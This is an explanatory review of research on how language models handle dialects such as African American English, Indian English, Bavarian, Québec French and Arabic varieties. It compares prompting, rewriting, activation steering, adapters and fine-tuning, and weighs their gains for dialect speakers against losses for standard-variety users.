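Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't reliably narrow the gap between SAE and AAE, but AAE speakers may care more about whether it improves the answers they get. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy in AAE for nine of the twelve models tested with and without it. Llama-3.1-70B rose from 59.9% to 71.1% and GPT-4o from 71.6% to 78.4%. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 46.0% to 41.6%. GPT-4 fell from 61.2% to 59.0% in AAE, even though it rose from 67.8% to 70.6% in SAE.

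Reasoning also helps models recognise a user's language variety. On the *DialectLLM* benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 was better at naming the variety and choosing a suitable reply with its reasoning mode switched on. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, also beat DeepSeek-V3.1, though other differences between the two models may explain part of the gap. Reasoning makes responses slower and longer.

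### Rewriting the question in the standard variety

A model that does better in SAE can be told to rephrase each question in Standard English before answering it. When Lin and colleagues tried this, accuracy on AAE questions generally rose, but it stayed below the accuracy on SAE questions without rephrasing. The replies also tended to be longer, so an AAE user who pays by the token would pay more and still get less accurate answers than an SAE user. Rephrasing generally improved the answers to SAE questions too, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from restating the problem rather than from removing the dialect.

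The results are better for translation. *ViDia2Std* (2026) found that converting Vietnamese dialect sentences into standard Vietnamese before translating them into English gave better translations than translating them directly, on every system tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each translation was acceptable, and inconsistency in those judgements was a substantial source of error, according to the study's error analysis. Translation also suits this approach because the user has asked for English and loses little if an intermediate step removes the dialect.

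Rewriting fails when the rewriter misreads the dialect. *DialectGen* (Zhou, An and colleagues, 2025) tested image generators with prompts that differed by one word, such as "brand new sneakers" and "brand new kicks". The table shows the percentage drop from the Standard American English (SAE) score in how well DALL-E 3's pictures matched the intended scene when a short prompt contained the dialect word.

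| Variety | Loss without rewriting | Loss with rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | 42.0% | 26.9% |
| Indian English | 31.9% | 23.1% |
| Singaporean English | 25.6% | 12.7% |
| AAE | 19.0% | 22.1% |
| British English | 3.6% | 6.5% |

Rewriting the prompt helped with three varieties but made the results slightly worse for AAE and British English, possibly because some AAE words in the test have another meaning in SAE. "Whip" can mean a car in AAE, and a rewriter that takes it literally will add details about the wrong object. An unfamiliar word such as the Indian English "brinjal" (aubergine) is at least recognisable as one that needs translating.

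Bavarian vocabulary causes similar trouble. *Make Every Letter Count* asked six models to classify a Standard German word as the equivalent of a Bavarian word, an inflected form of that equivalent, or unrelated. Their average scores over 13 wordings of the prompt were between 0.28 and 0.37, where 1 is perfect and guessing among three equally common answers would score about 0.33. A model that can't recognise a correct equivalent is a poor choice for rewriting a Bavarian question.

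Adding a checking step might catch some mistakes. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (2025) divides the work between two "agents", each a language model with its own instructions. The first rewrites the user's question in SAE, the second decides whether a passage of a privacy policy is relevant to the question, and the first then checks that decision. This takes at least three steps instead of one, and if the first agent misreads the question when rewriting it, it may misread it again when checking.

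Even a fluent rewrite can lose information. Changing "Sue be singing" to "Sue is singing" turns a habit into something happening now. A Javanese question in krama shows how formal the user is being, and a model given only a ngoko version can't match that formality in its reply. If the user wants help with a poem or a message to a friend, rewriting it in the standard variety removes the voice they wanted to keep. A safer design would give the model both versions and use the rewrite only as a guide to meaning. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the model still had the original question, but a gap remained.

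### An audit of models' preference for SAE

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, published in July 2026 and revised in October, reports that after the AAE text "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models tested preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The study mainly uses "bias" to mean such a preference between two continuations with the same meaning, so a model could be biased and still answer every AAE question correctly.

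The models have between 14 and 70 billion parameters, and none is among today's strongest. The researchers tested them on REAL-AAE, which has 17,479 triplets built from tweets that an earlier project had identified as AAE. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into SAE and then translated the result back into AAE, and each triplet contains the original tweet and the two translations.

The first test asks a model to label each version as positive, negative or neutral. If the AAE and SAE labels differ, the cause could be the dialect or a translation that changed the meaning. The researchers' measure, conditional Dialect Group Invariance (cDGI), is meant to separate the two:

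cDGI = P(AAE label = SAE label, given that AAE label = back-translation label)

The measure counts only tweets whose original and back-translation receive the same label. If the SAE translation had altered the sentiment, the back-translation would probably carry the same error and receive a different label from the original, so the tweet would be excluded. The researchers also kept only back-translations that at least two of their three native speakers judged natural. Back-translation checks can still miss some errors. In one SAE version, "bull ish" became "nonsense", which is milder, so a model could reasonably label the two differently.

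Gemma-3 had the highest cDGI, 0.87, followed by Phi-4 (0.83), Mistral Small 3.1 (0.82), Phi-3 (0.79), a small version of DeepSeek-R1 (0.58) and Llama-3.1-70B (0.53). The researchers conclude that sentiment labels depend on dialect for 13% to 48% of the tweets that pass the check. The upper end of that range is misleading, because Llama and DeepSeek seem to change their labels after almost any rewording. The researchers' other figures imply that Llama gave the two AAE versions of a tweet the same label only about 50% of the time, and the AAE and SAE versions the same label 47% of the time. DeepSeek's figures were 46% and 49%. The other four models gave the two AAE versions the same label 91% to 97% of the time, but the AAE and SAE versions only 78% to 85% of the time, which is much better evidence of a dialect effect.

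For the second test, the researchers cut each tweet into a context and a continuation, and asked the models to choose between the AAE and SAE continuations. After an AAE context, four models chose SAE more often, from 55% of the time for Llama to 70% for Phi-3. DeepSeek split evenly, and Gemma-3 chose AAE 63% of the time. The result depends heavily on where the tweets are cut. With another cutting point, all six models chose the AAE continuation more than half the time. The researchers attribute this to missing or repeated words where the SAE continuation meets the AAE context, and therefore rely more on a score based on probabilities:

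score = average of log [P(SAE continuation) / P(AAE continuation)] after an SAE context + the same log ratio after an AAE context

A positive score means that the model assigns SAE a higher probability overall. All six models had positive scores, but they may still respond to the user's dialect. If an AAE context makes AAE more likely by as much as an SAE context makes it less likely, the two effects cancel, and the score reflects only the model's general preference. Separate perplexity measurements are more direct evidence, since the SAE continuation was easier for all six models to predict even after AAE.

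The researchers used the same score to find which AAE features are associated with the strongest preference for SAE. They compared auxiliary forms ("we was"), markers of habit or completion ("he be working"), words placed before the verb ("she done finished") and clause-level grammar, mainly negative concord ("ain't nobody"). Clause-level grammar had the highest score in every model, so by this measure negative concord is the strongest trigger of the preference. It isn't necessarily the feature most likely to cause a wrong answer. The scores also appear to be totals over a whole continuation, so longer sentences could raise them too.

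### Adding a dialect direction while the model runs

Activation steering alters the hidden states that pass from layer to layer. The researchers' version has four steps:

1. Run 7,000 AAE contexts and their SAE versions through the model, and record the hidden states at the last token of each.
2. In each layer, subtract the SAE state from the AAE state and average the differences. Scaled to a length of 1, this average is the dialect direction.
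3. Add noise to the AAE features in 1,200 other sentences, then restore the original hidden states one layer at a time. Select the four layers where this does most to restore the preference for AAE.
4. While the model runs, add the direction to the hidden state of every token in those layers.

For layer *l*, the last step is:

new state = old state + *β* × *w*ₗ × *v*ₗ

Here *v*ₗ is the dialect direction, *w*ₗ is larger for the layers that mattered most in step 3, and *β* sets the overall strength. The researchers chose *β* for each model using 1,000 further pairs and tested the method on 2,000 new ones. The table shows how often each model chose the continuation that matched the context.

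| Model | AAE, unaided | AAE, instruction | AAE, four examples | AAE, steered | SAE, unaided | SAE, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 41.5% | 44.8% | 58.3% | 89.1% | 88.7% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 38.6% | 42.5% | 56.9% | 79.7% | 78.2% |
| Mistral | 29.5% | 33.9% | 36.3% | 50.1% | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8% | 48.7% | 51.6% | 66.2% | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9% | 44.4% | 48.4% | 61.0% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
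| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3% | 44.5% | 48.1% | 65.4% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

Steering raised the AAE figures by 18 to 24 points, compared with 2 to 6 for an instruction and 5 to 10 for four worked examples. The instruction told the models to treat the dialects as equivalent and judge only by meaning. Both continuations mean the same thing, so this gave the models no basis for preferring AAE. The worked examples are a fairer comparison because they marked the matching continuation as correct. Steering raised the figures roughly three times as much as the examples did. In a separate test, asking for the most "stylistically consistent" continuation raised the share of AAE choices by less than one point on average.

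The unaided figures are puzzling, though, because Gemma-3 chose AAE 63% of the time in the audit but only 43% here. Steering therefore only returned it to about its audit level. The researchers note that the two tests used different parts of the collection, but chance should account for only two or three points of the 20-point gap. Comparisons within the table are safer because every method was tested on the same questions.

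Three AAE speakers from the research team also compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE contexts, without knowing which was which. They judged the steered text a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of comparisons and the unsteered text in 9.8%. They found exaggerated AAE in 5.1% of the steered continuations and 35.2% of the unsteered ones, so the unsteered models often caricatured AAE as well as correcting it. The comparison included no prompted continuations, so it is unknown whether a good prompt would have done as well.

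Steering at the chosen strengths did little harm for SAE speakers. Perplexity on SAE text rose by less than 5% for five models, but by 19% for Phi-3. Accuracy on samples of MMLU and GSM8K rose or fell by at most 2.5 points. But when the researchers raised *β* to 1 for Phi-4, the rate at which it chose SAE after an SAE context fell from 89% to 68%. A developer would have to set the strength separately for each model and check it on both varieties.

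The study didn't test whether steering helps models answer AAE questions correctly. Steering requires access to the hidden states, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. Judging by the survey in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, many AAE speakers also wouldn't want it on all the time. Setting *β* to zero restores the original model, so a company could let users turn steering on and off.

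## Training on dialect and its effect on other users

Training changes parameters that every user of the model shares, so its effects, unlike those of steering, are hard to limit to the people it is meant to help. A model trained to understand AAE better could become worse at SAE, Indian English or arithmetic.

To close a dialect gap without harm, training should raise scores in the target dialect without lowering scores in the standard variety, in other dialects or on general skills. Measuring the gap alone is not enough to confirm this, because the gap also narrows when the standard variety's score drops. Narrowing a gap by lowering the score of the group that did better is called levelling down.

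### Small add-ons for English dialects

Early methods avoided the problem by leaving the original model unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's parameters and trains a small set of new ones beside them. For example, if one part of a model is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers (about 16.8 million), LoRA could add two smaller tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product is a correction to the full table. The smaller tables contain 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% as many as the full table, and removing them restores the original model exactly.

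*Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) introduces HyperLoRA, which generates such add-ons automatically. A second network receives a list of a dialect's grammatical features from eWAVE and produces an add-on for that dialect. It is trained to make the model's internal representations of dialect and SAE sentences match. Dialects share many features. For example, East Anglian speakers can say "the man I met's girlfriend", and Indian and Hong Kong English speakers use the same construction less often. Because of this overlap, the network can produce an add-on for a dialect that was not in its training data.

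HyperLoRA and TADA, another method from 2023, were built for older kinds of model. *Predicting the Target Word of Game-playing Conversations using a Low-Rank Dialect Adapter* (Srirag, Joshi and Eisenstein, 2024) extended the idea to decoder models, the kind behind today's chatbots. All three methods are meant to help models understand dialect, not write it.

### Training on 18 varieties of English

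*DiaLLM*, published in July 2026, tests much more extensive training on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The researchers first gave each model continual pretraining on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing sampled by region. They used 18 varieties, including those of India, Nigeria, Jamaica and Hong Kong. Most of the text is fairly formal, such as legal proceedings, academic writing and scripted broadcasts.

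They then fine-tuned each model in two ways. A general version learned from good answers in standard English. Three targeted versions learned from answers that Multi-VALUE, the rule-based converter, had put into Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Finally, the researchers compared three methods of preference training:

- Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Here the preferred reply was the dialect conversion and the other was its standard original.
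- Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several replies to a prompt, scores them, and makes the ones above the group's average more likely, token by token.
- Group Sequence Policy Optimisation (GSPO) works similarly but bases its adjustments on the probability of the whole reply.

The table shows the general versions' scores up to the end of fine-tuning. The SAE scores come from GLUE, a group of tests of language understanding, with tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The AAE scores come from VALUE, which uses rules to convert GLUE's texts into AAE.

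| Model | SAE, original | SAE, after pretraining | SAE, after fine-tuning | AAE, original | AAE, after pretraining | AAE, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 50.3 | 65.6 |
| Llama | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 38.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemma | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 42.3 | 43.7 |

Continual pretraining on varied English lowered all six scores. The gap between SAE and AAE scores narrowed in all three models, but only because SAE scores fell further. AAE scores didn't rise until the models were later fine-tuned on standard English.

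### Where the narrowing came from

Any change in a gap has two sources. If *S* and *D* are the standard and dialect scores, with 0 for before training and 1 for after, then:

narrowing = (*S*₀ − *D*₀) − (*S*₁ − *D*₁) = (*D*₁ − *D*₀) + (*S*₀ − *S*₁)

The term (*D*₁ − *D*₀) is what dialect users gained, and (*S*₀ − *S*₁) is what standard users lost. For Llama, the gap shrank by 4.2 points, from 9.7 to 5.5, because AAE users gained 0.6 points and SAE users lost 3.6.

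| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Narrowing | AAE gain | SAE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 12.3 | −1.6 | 13.9 | 9.5 | 4.4 |
| Llama | 9.7 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Gemma | 10.0 | 7.1 | 2.9 | −9.1 | 12.0 |

About two-thirds of the narrowing in Qwen's gap between African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE) came from better AAE scores. For Llama, 86% of the narrowing came from worse SAE scores. Gemma became worse for both groups, and its gap narrowed only because its SAE scores fell more. All three models would look like successes if only the gaps were reported.

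Qwen improved for AAE users but got worse for SAE users. If everyone asked the same number of questions, at least 32% of users would have to write in AAE for the average score to rise (4.4 / 13.9). One could still defend this trade because AAE users had worse service to begin with, but a company could also avoid it by keeping the original model for SAE users. The same defence doesn't work for Llama, because SAE users lost 3.6 points and AAE users gained almost nothing.

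These figures depend on the two tests being comparable, which is doubtful. After fine-tuning, Qwen scored higher in AAE than in SAE, and a rule-based conversion should not make the same questions easier. *DiaLLM* gives a single average for each test, so the two averages may cover different tasks. Most GLUE tasks offer only two or three answers, and many scores are not far above what guessing would produce. Fine-tuning may have taught Qwen to answer in the expected form rather than to understand AAE better. The changes within each test are more reliable evidence than the gaps between the two tests.

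In addition, none of the 18 training collections is devoted to AAE. A third test, BESSTIE, covers British, Indian and Australian English, which the training text did include. In recognising positive and negative opinions, the general version of Qwen improved from 86.1 to 90.2, but Llama fell from 87.1 to 84.7 and Gemma from 85.2 to 82.5. In detecting sarcasm, Qwen gained 4.0 points, Llama stayed level and Gemma lost 8.6.

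### Losses in reasoning and in other dialects

The researchers tested general skills with BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Pretraining and fine-tuning lowered Qwen's score from 70.0 to 53.7 and Gemma's from 48.7 to 40.3, while Llama's barely changed (46.5 to 45.6). DPO then raised Qwen's score to 74.2, above its original score. Preference training on dialect is unlikely to have improved Qwen's reasoning enough to add 20 points. The model had probably kept much of the skill but stopped giving its answers in a form the test accepted.

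By contrast, Llama's reasoning score fell to 30.7 after GRPO and 34.1 after GSPO. Its GLUE score changed by less than half a point in both cases, so a developer who checked only GLUE would have missed a loss of up to a third in the reasoning score.

The targeted versions show what training for one dialect can do to speakers of another. The table gives their AAE scores after fine-tuning.

| Model | Original | General | Australian | Indian | Northern British |
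|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 56.1 | 65.6 | 55.9 | 52.9 | 58.3 |
| Llama | 43.2 | 43.8 | 45.4 | 48.3 | 45.7 |
| Gemma | 52.8 | 43.7 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 48.9 |

Qwen's Indian English version handled AAE worse than the original model did. Llama's Indian English version handled it better than the original Llama, and also scored slightly higher in SAE (54.3, up from 52.9). Llama's Northern British version also improved in both. These two Llama versions are the only fine-tuned models in the study that improved in AAE without getting worse in SAE.

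The pattern is too irregular to support a rule about which dialects help each other. Llama's Australian version scored 46.3 in SAE, 8 points below its Indian version, although both were trained on conversions of the same answers. The researchers used one random seed throughout, so some of this could be chance variation between training runs, and a change as small as Llama's 0.6-point gain in AAE is not evidence of improvement.

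### Dialect text or further training as such

*DiaLLM* also lacks a comparison model that had the same amount of further training on standard English, so the gains and losses could have come from further training in general rather than from the dialect text.

In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) ran this control for dialects of German, Italian and Arabic. They continued training Llama-2-7B on ordinary web text, nearly all of it in the standard varieties, and trained other copies on the same text with disturbances such as random typing errors. They then froze each model, trained a small classifier on its hidden states using only standard-language examples, and tested the classifier on dialects. The table shows average dialect scores for six of the nine tasks.

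| Task | Original | Plain standard text | Text with typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, recognising a request | 61.1 | 65.4 | 71.2 |
| German, finding names | 42.7 | 42.7 | 45.7 |
| Italian, recognising a request | 70.4 | 74.1 | 76.5 |
| Arabic, identifying a topic | 73.9 | 76.8 | 77.6 |
| Arabic, detecting sentiment | 54.5 | 59.1 | 59.3 |
| Arabic, finding names | 50.3 | 54.0 | 52.7 |

Training on plain standard text raised dialect scores by an average of 2.8 points across all nine tasks, and training on text with typing errors raised them by 4.3. About two-thirds of the larger gain was therefore possible without training on anything that resembles dialect.

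Training on typing errors helped most in German, whose dialects in these tests differ from the standard largely in spelling. The original model classified the South Tyrolean request *stell an Wecker af 10 in der friah* ("set an alarm for 10 in the morning") as a restaurant booking, while the model trained on typing errors classified it correctly. In Arabic, where dialects differ more in vocabulary and grammar, this training helped little or not at all.

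This training also did little harm to the standard varieties. For recognising German requests, the dialect score rose by ten points and the standard score rose from 94.2 to 95.5, so the gap narrowed without any loss in standard German. There were exceptions, such as picking out details like times and places, which became slightly less accurate in standard German, falling from 30.8 to 28.6. The classification tests didn't measure the effect on general skills such as reasoning or following instructions.

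Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's other skills when the training data contains no dialect. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on translation to and from Arabic lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average on eight general benchmarks from 66.8 to 58.5. Its score for following instructions fell from 78.7 to 56.9. Mixing other kinds of examples into the training data raised the average to between 59.8 and 62.5. A method that penalises changes to the parameters most important for earlier skills raised it to 66.1 at best.

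The damage in *DiaLLM* could likewise come from the intensity of the training. The researchers report 64,000 training steps with a batch size of 512. If the batch size counts passages of a few hundred tokens each, the models trained on the same 20 million tokens hundreds of times. That much repetition could weaken other skills regardless of the language variety used in the text.

### A reward for dialect features

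GRPO and GSPO need a score for each reply. *DiaLLM* calculates it from three parts, each put on a common scale:

reward = 0.8 × dialect score + 0.1 × COMET + 0.1 × similarity

The last two parts compare the meaning of the reply with that of a reference answer. The dialect score comes from a classifier that estimates the probability *p* that each feature on a list is present in the reply:

dialect score = log(1 + *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)

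The list has 20 features for Australian English, 30 for Northern British and 38 for Indian. A reply with two unmistakable features scores log 3, or about 1.10, and one with six scores log 7, or about 1.95. The formula doesn't account for how often speakers use a feature or whether it suits the sentence. Twenty features at a probability of 0.1 each also score the same as two certain ones, so a model can raise its score with text that seems slightly non-standard in many ways but has no clear dialect features. The classifier learned from sentences converted by rules, so it may also score text higher for matching the converter's patterns than for matching how speakers use the dialect.

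The researchers checked the results with a separate program that looks for distinctive words, spellings and constructions. It misses many features but seldom reports one that isn't there. The table gives averages for the targeted versions, with the program's counts per 1,000 tokens.

| Model | Measure | Fine-tuning only | DPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | dialect score | 1.54 | 1.47 | 1.60 | 1.55 |
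| Llama | separate count | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.50 |
| Qwen | dialect score | 1.55 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.56 |
| Qwen | separate count | 2.34 | 2.32 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Gemma | dialect score | 1.57 | 1.50 | 1.63 | 1.62 |
| Gemma | separate count | 2.36 | 1.79 | 1.69 | 1.44 |

GRPO optimized for the reward most strongly and got the highest dialect score in every model, but in Llama and Qwen the separate program found the fewest features after GRPO training. DPO, which doesn't use this reward, had the lowest dialect scores but did better on the separate count in those two models.

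Speakers' judgements of Llama's replies partly agree with this. For each of 25 prompts, two speakers per variety chose the most dialectal of three replies, one from each preference method. They chose GRPO's replies least often for all three varieties. They chose DPO's most often for Indian and Northern British English (50% and 52% of choices) and GSPO's most often for Australian English. But the two Indian English judges picked the same reply for only 3 of the 25 prompts, fewer than expected by chance, so the ranking is weak evidence by itself. GRPO also did not clearly improve on fine-tuning alone.

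Fine-tuning on converted answers had a much clearer effect. Excluding ties, judges found the targeted version more dialectal than the general one in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British, but only 48% for Australian. More dialectal replies were not necessarily better, since some replies put dialect grammar into the sort of sentence that chatbots write, such as "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating" for Indian English and "align with me core values" for Northern British.

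Benchmark scores did not reflect most of these changes. GRPO moved the SAE and AAE scores of Qwen's Indian English version by at most 0.2 points, while the separate count for Qwen fell by more than half on average. Continual pretraining, by contrast, lowered benchmark scores considerably, but the models still used almost no Indian English features until the researchers fine-tuned them on converted answers. A developer who wants a model to write in a dialect therefore has to test its writing directly.

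### Québec French

Khan, Saidani and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA add-ons for three small models on 86.6 million tokens of Québec French, from old novels to web forums, in *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models*. They report that Llama-3.1-8B gained an average of 1.7 points on four Québec French tests and 13.0 on four general French ones. If those results were right, dialect training would have helped users of standard French more than users of Québec French.

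The general French gain is mostly an artefact of the scoring. The tests use macro-F1, which calculates a score for each possible answer and averages them. On a yes/no test with equal numbers of each, a model that always answers yes scores about 33, and one that guesses at random scores about 50. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.4 for sentiment in film reviews and 34.1 for recognising paraphrases, so it was giving nearly the same answer every time. After training, it scored 57.1 and 49.8. Its answers were more varied, but on paraphrases it did no better than random guessing.

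*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Khan, Khoury and Kosseim, 2026), a follow-up, used a sounder design. The researchers trained nine models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 30 million tokens each, and paired tests of Québec French with similar tests of standard French. They counted the option to which a model assigned the highest probability as its answer. After training on the formal part of the collection (books, Wikipedia and news), CroissantLLM, a small French and English model, improved from 27.5 to 35.7 at choosing the meanings of Québec expressions. The two models with the highest starting scores, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, fell by 1.4 and 2.2 points. The researchers caution that larger updates or more text might still help strong models.

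Training on forum posts, comments and transcribed speech lowered scores on Québec expressions in eight of the nine models, by 4.0 points on average, and raised scores on standard French expressions in all nine, by 5.0. The gap widened by about nine points even though the text came from Québec speakers.

Most of CroissantLLM's gain came from books. Leaving them out of the full mixture lowered its score on Québec expressions from 33.7 to 28.3, close to its starting score, whereas leaving out Wikipedia changed nothing. Doubling the amount of text added only 0.1 points. The books date from 1800 to 1960, and the researchers suggest that they contain the traditional expressions the test covers. This makes the result less useful for today's users. A Montrealer who types as people do on forums might be better served by a model trained on forum text, and this test wouldn't show that.

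CroissantLLM also paid for its gain elsewhere. The table shows its scores after different kinds of training.

| Training text | Québec expressions | Québec grammar | Reading standard French |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 89.2 | 56.2 |
| Formal Québec French | 35.7 | 89.9 | 37.7 |
| Half formal, half informal | 33.7 | 90.2 | 40.8 |
| Informal Québec French | 28.2 | 88.5 | 38.9 |

The reading test asks yes/no questions about a passage. A score of 37.7 is close to what a model would score by always giving the same answer, so the model may have come to favor one answer rather than lost the ability to read. Either way, a user would get more wrong answers. The test has only 178 questions, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but scores on it also fell for all three models in the 2025 experiment.

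Replacing half of the Québec text with standard French raised the reading score from 40.8 to 50.1 without lowering the score on Québec expressions. The average of four general French tests did not reflect this recovery. It stayed near 38.8 however much standard French the researchers added, because sentiment scores fell as reading scores rose. Including some standard text is therefore an easy precaution, but developers have to check each test separately to know whether it worked.

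Perplexity is an even less reliable guide. Trained without the books, CroissantLLM had its best perplexity on Québec French (10.5, compared with 15.9 for the full mixture) but one of its worst scores on Québec expressions. The researchers attribute the lower perplexity to easier text rather than better knowledge of the dialect.

### Separate add-ons or one model for everyone

A developer can train one model on many dialects or keep a separate add-on for each. *Maastricht University at AMIYA* (2026) describes an Arabic system that uses a separate LoRA add-on for each dialect and task, so that training for one doesn't interfere with another. Speakers of the standard variety can keep using the original model. However, each new dialect requires training and storing more add-ons, and the system has to select the right one.

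One compromise is a mixture of experts, in which a small router chooses which of the model's specialised parts process each token. *MixtureKit* (2025) describes one for Egyptian Arabic, which people write in both Arabic and Latin letters. It has an expert for each script and keeps the original model as a third, with two of the three active at a time. It had broader general knowledge and better English than a version with only the script experts. The fine-tuning data also included English examples. A router that chooses token by token can handle someone who switches scripts within a message, which choosing one add-on for the whole message could not.

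Choosing an add-on requires guessing the user's dialect, and even an accurate detector can do more harm than good if few users write in dialect. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 users write in dialect, and the detector is right 90% of the time for both groups. The add-on goes to 45 dialect users and, by mistake, to 95 standard users. If it raises accuracy by 8 percentage points for dialect users and lowers it by 4 for standard users, and each user asks one question, then on average dialect users get 3.6 more right answers in total and standard users get 3.8 fewer.

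A detector that switched models only on strong evidence would do better. It might find 30 of the dialect users and misjudge 10 of the others, which would gain 2.4 right answers and lose 0.4. It would mostly miss dialect users whose messages contained few dialect features, and the original model should handle those messages fairly well.

Another risk is that a system confuses two dialects and uses the wrong add-on, which can leave a speaker worse off than no add-on at all, as Qwen's Indian English version shows. A model that recognises a dialect also may not understand it well. Altakrori and colleagues found that models' ability to identify an Arabic dialect was only moderately related to how well they answered questions in it, and that telling a model the dialect didn't consistently help.

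Guessing a user's dialect from their name, location or accent would be worse than guessing from their text, since many people from a region don't write its dialect and could reasonably resent the assumption. The safest arrangement is to keep the original model as the default, let users choose a dialect add-on, and suggest one only after a user has written several messages in clear dialect.

Honorifics raise the same problem within a single user's conversations. Someone who writes krama to a grandmother and ngoko to a friend needs the model to handle both. A model fine-tuned mainly on polite Javanese might start using krama with everyone, even as its score on polite sentences rose. Farhansyah and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier only labels sentences, so it can't show whether this happens. A developer who trains a model to write one honorific level should therefore report its scores at all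 the other levels, as well as its general skill scores before and after training.
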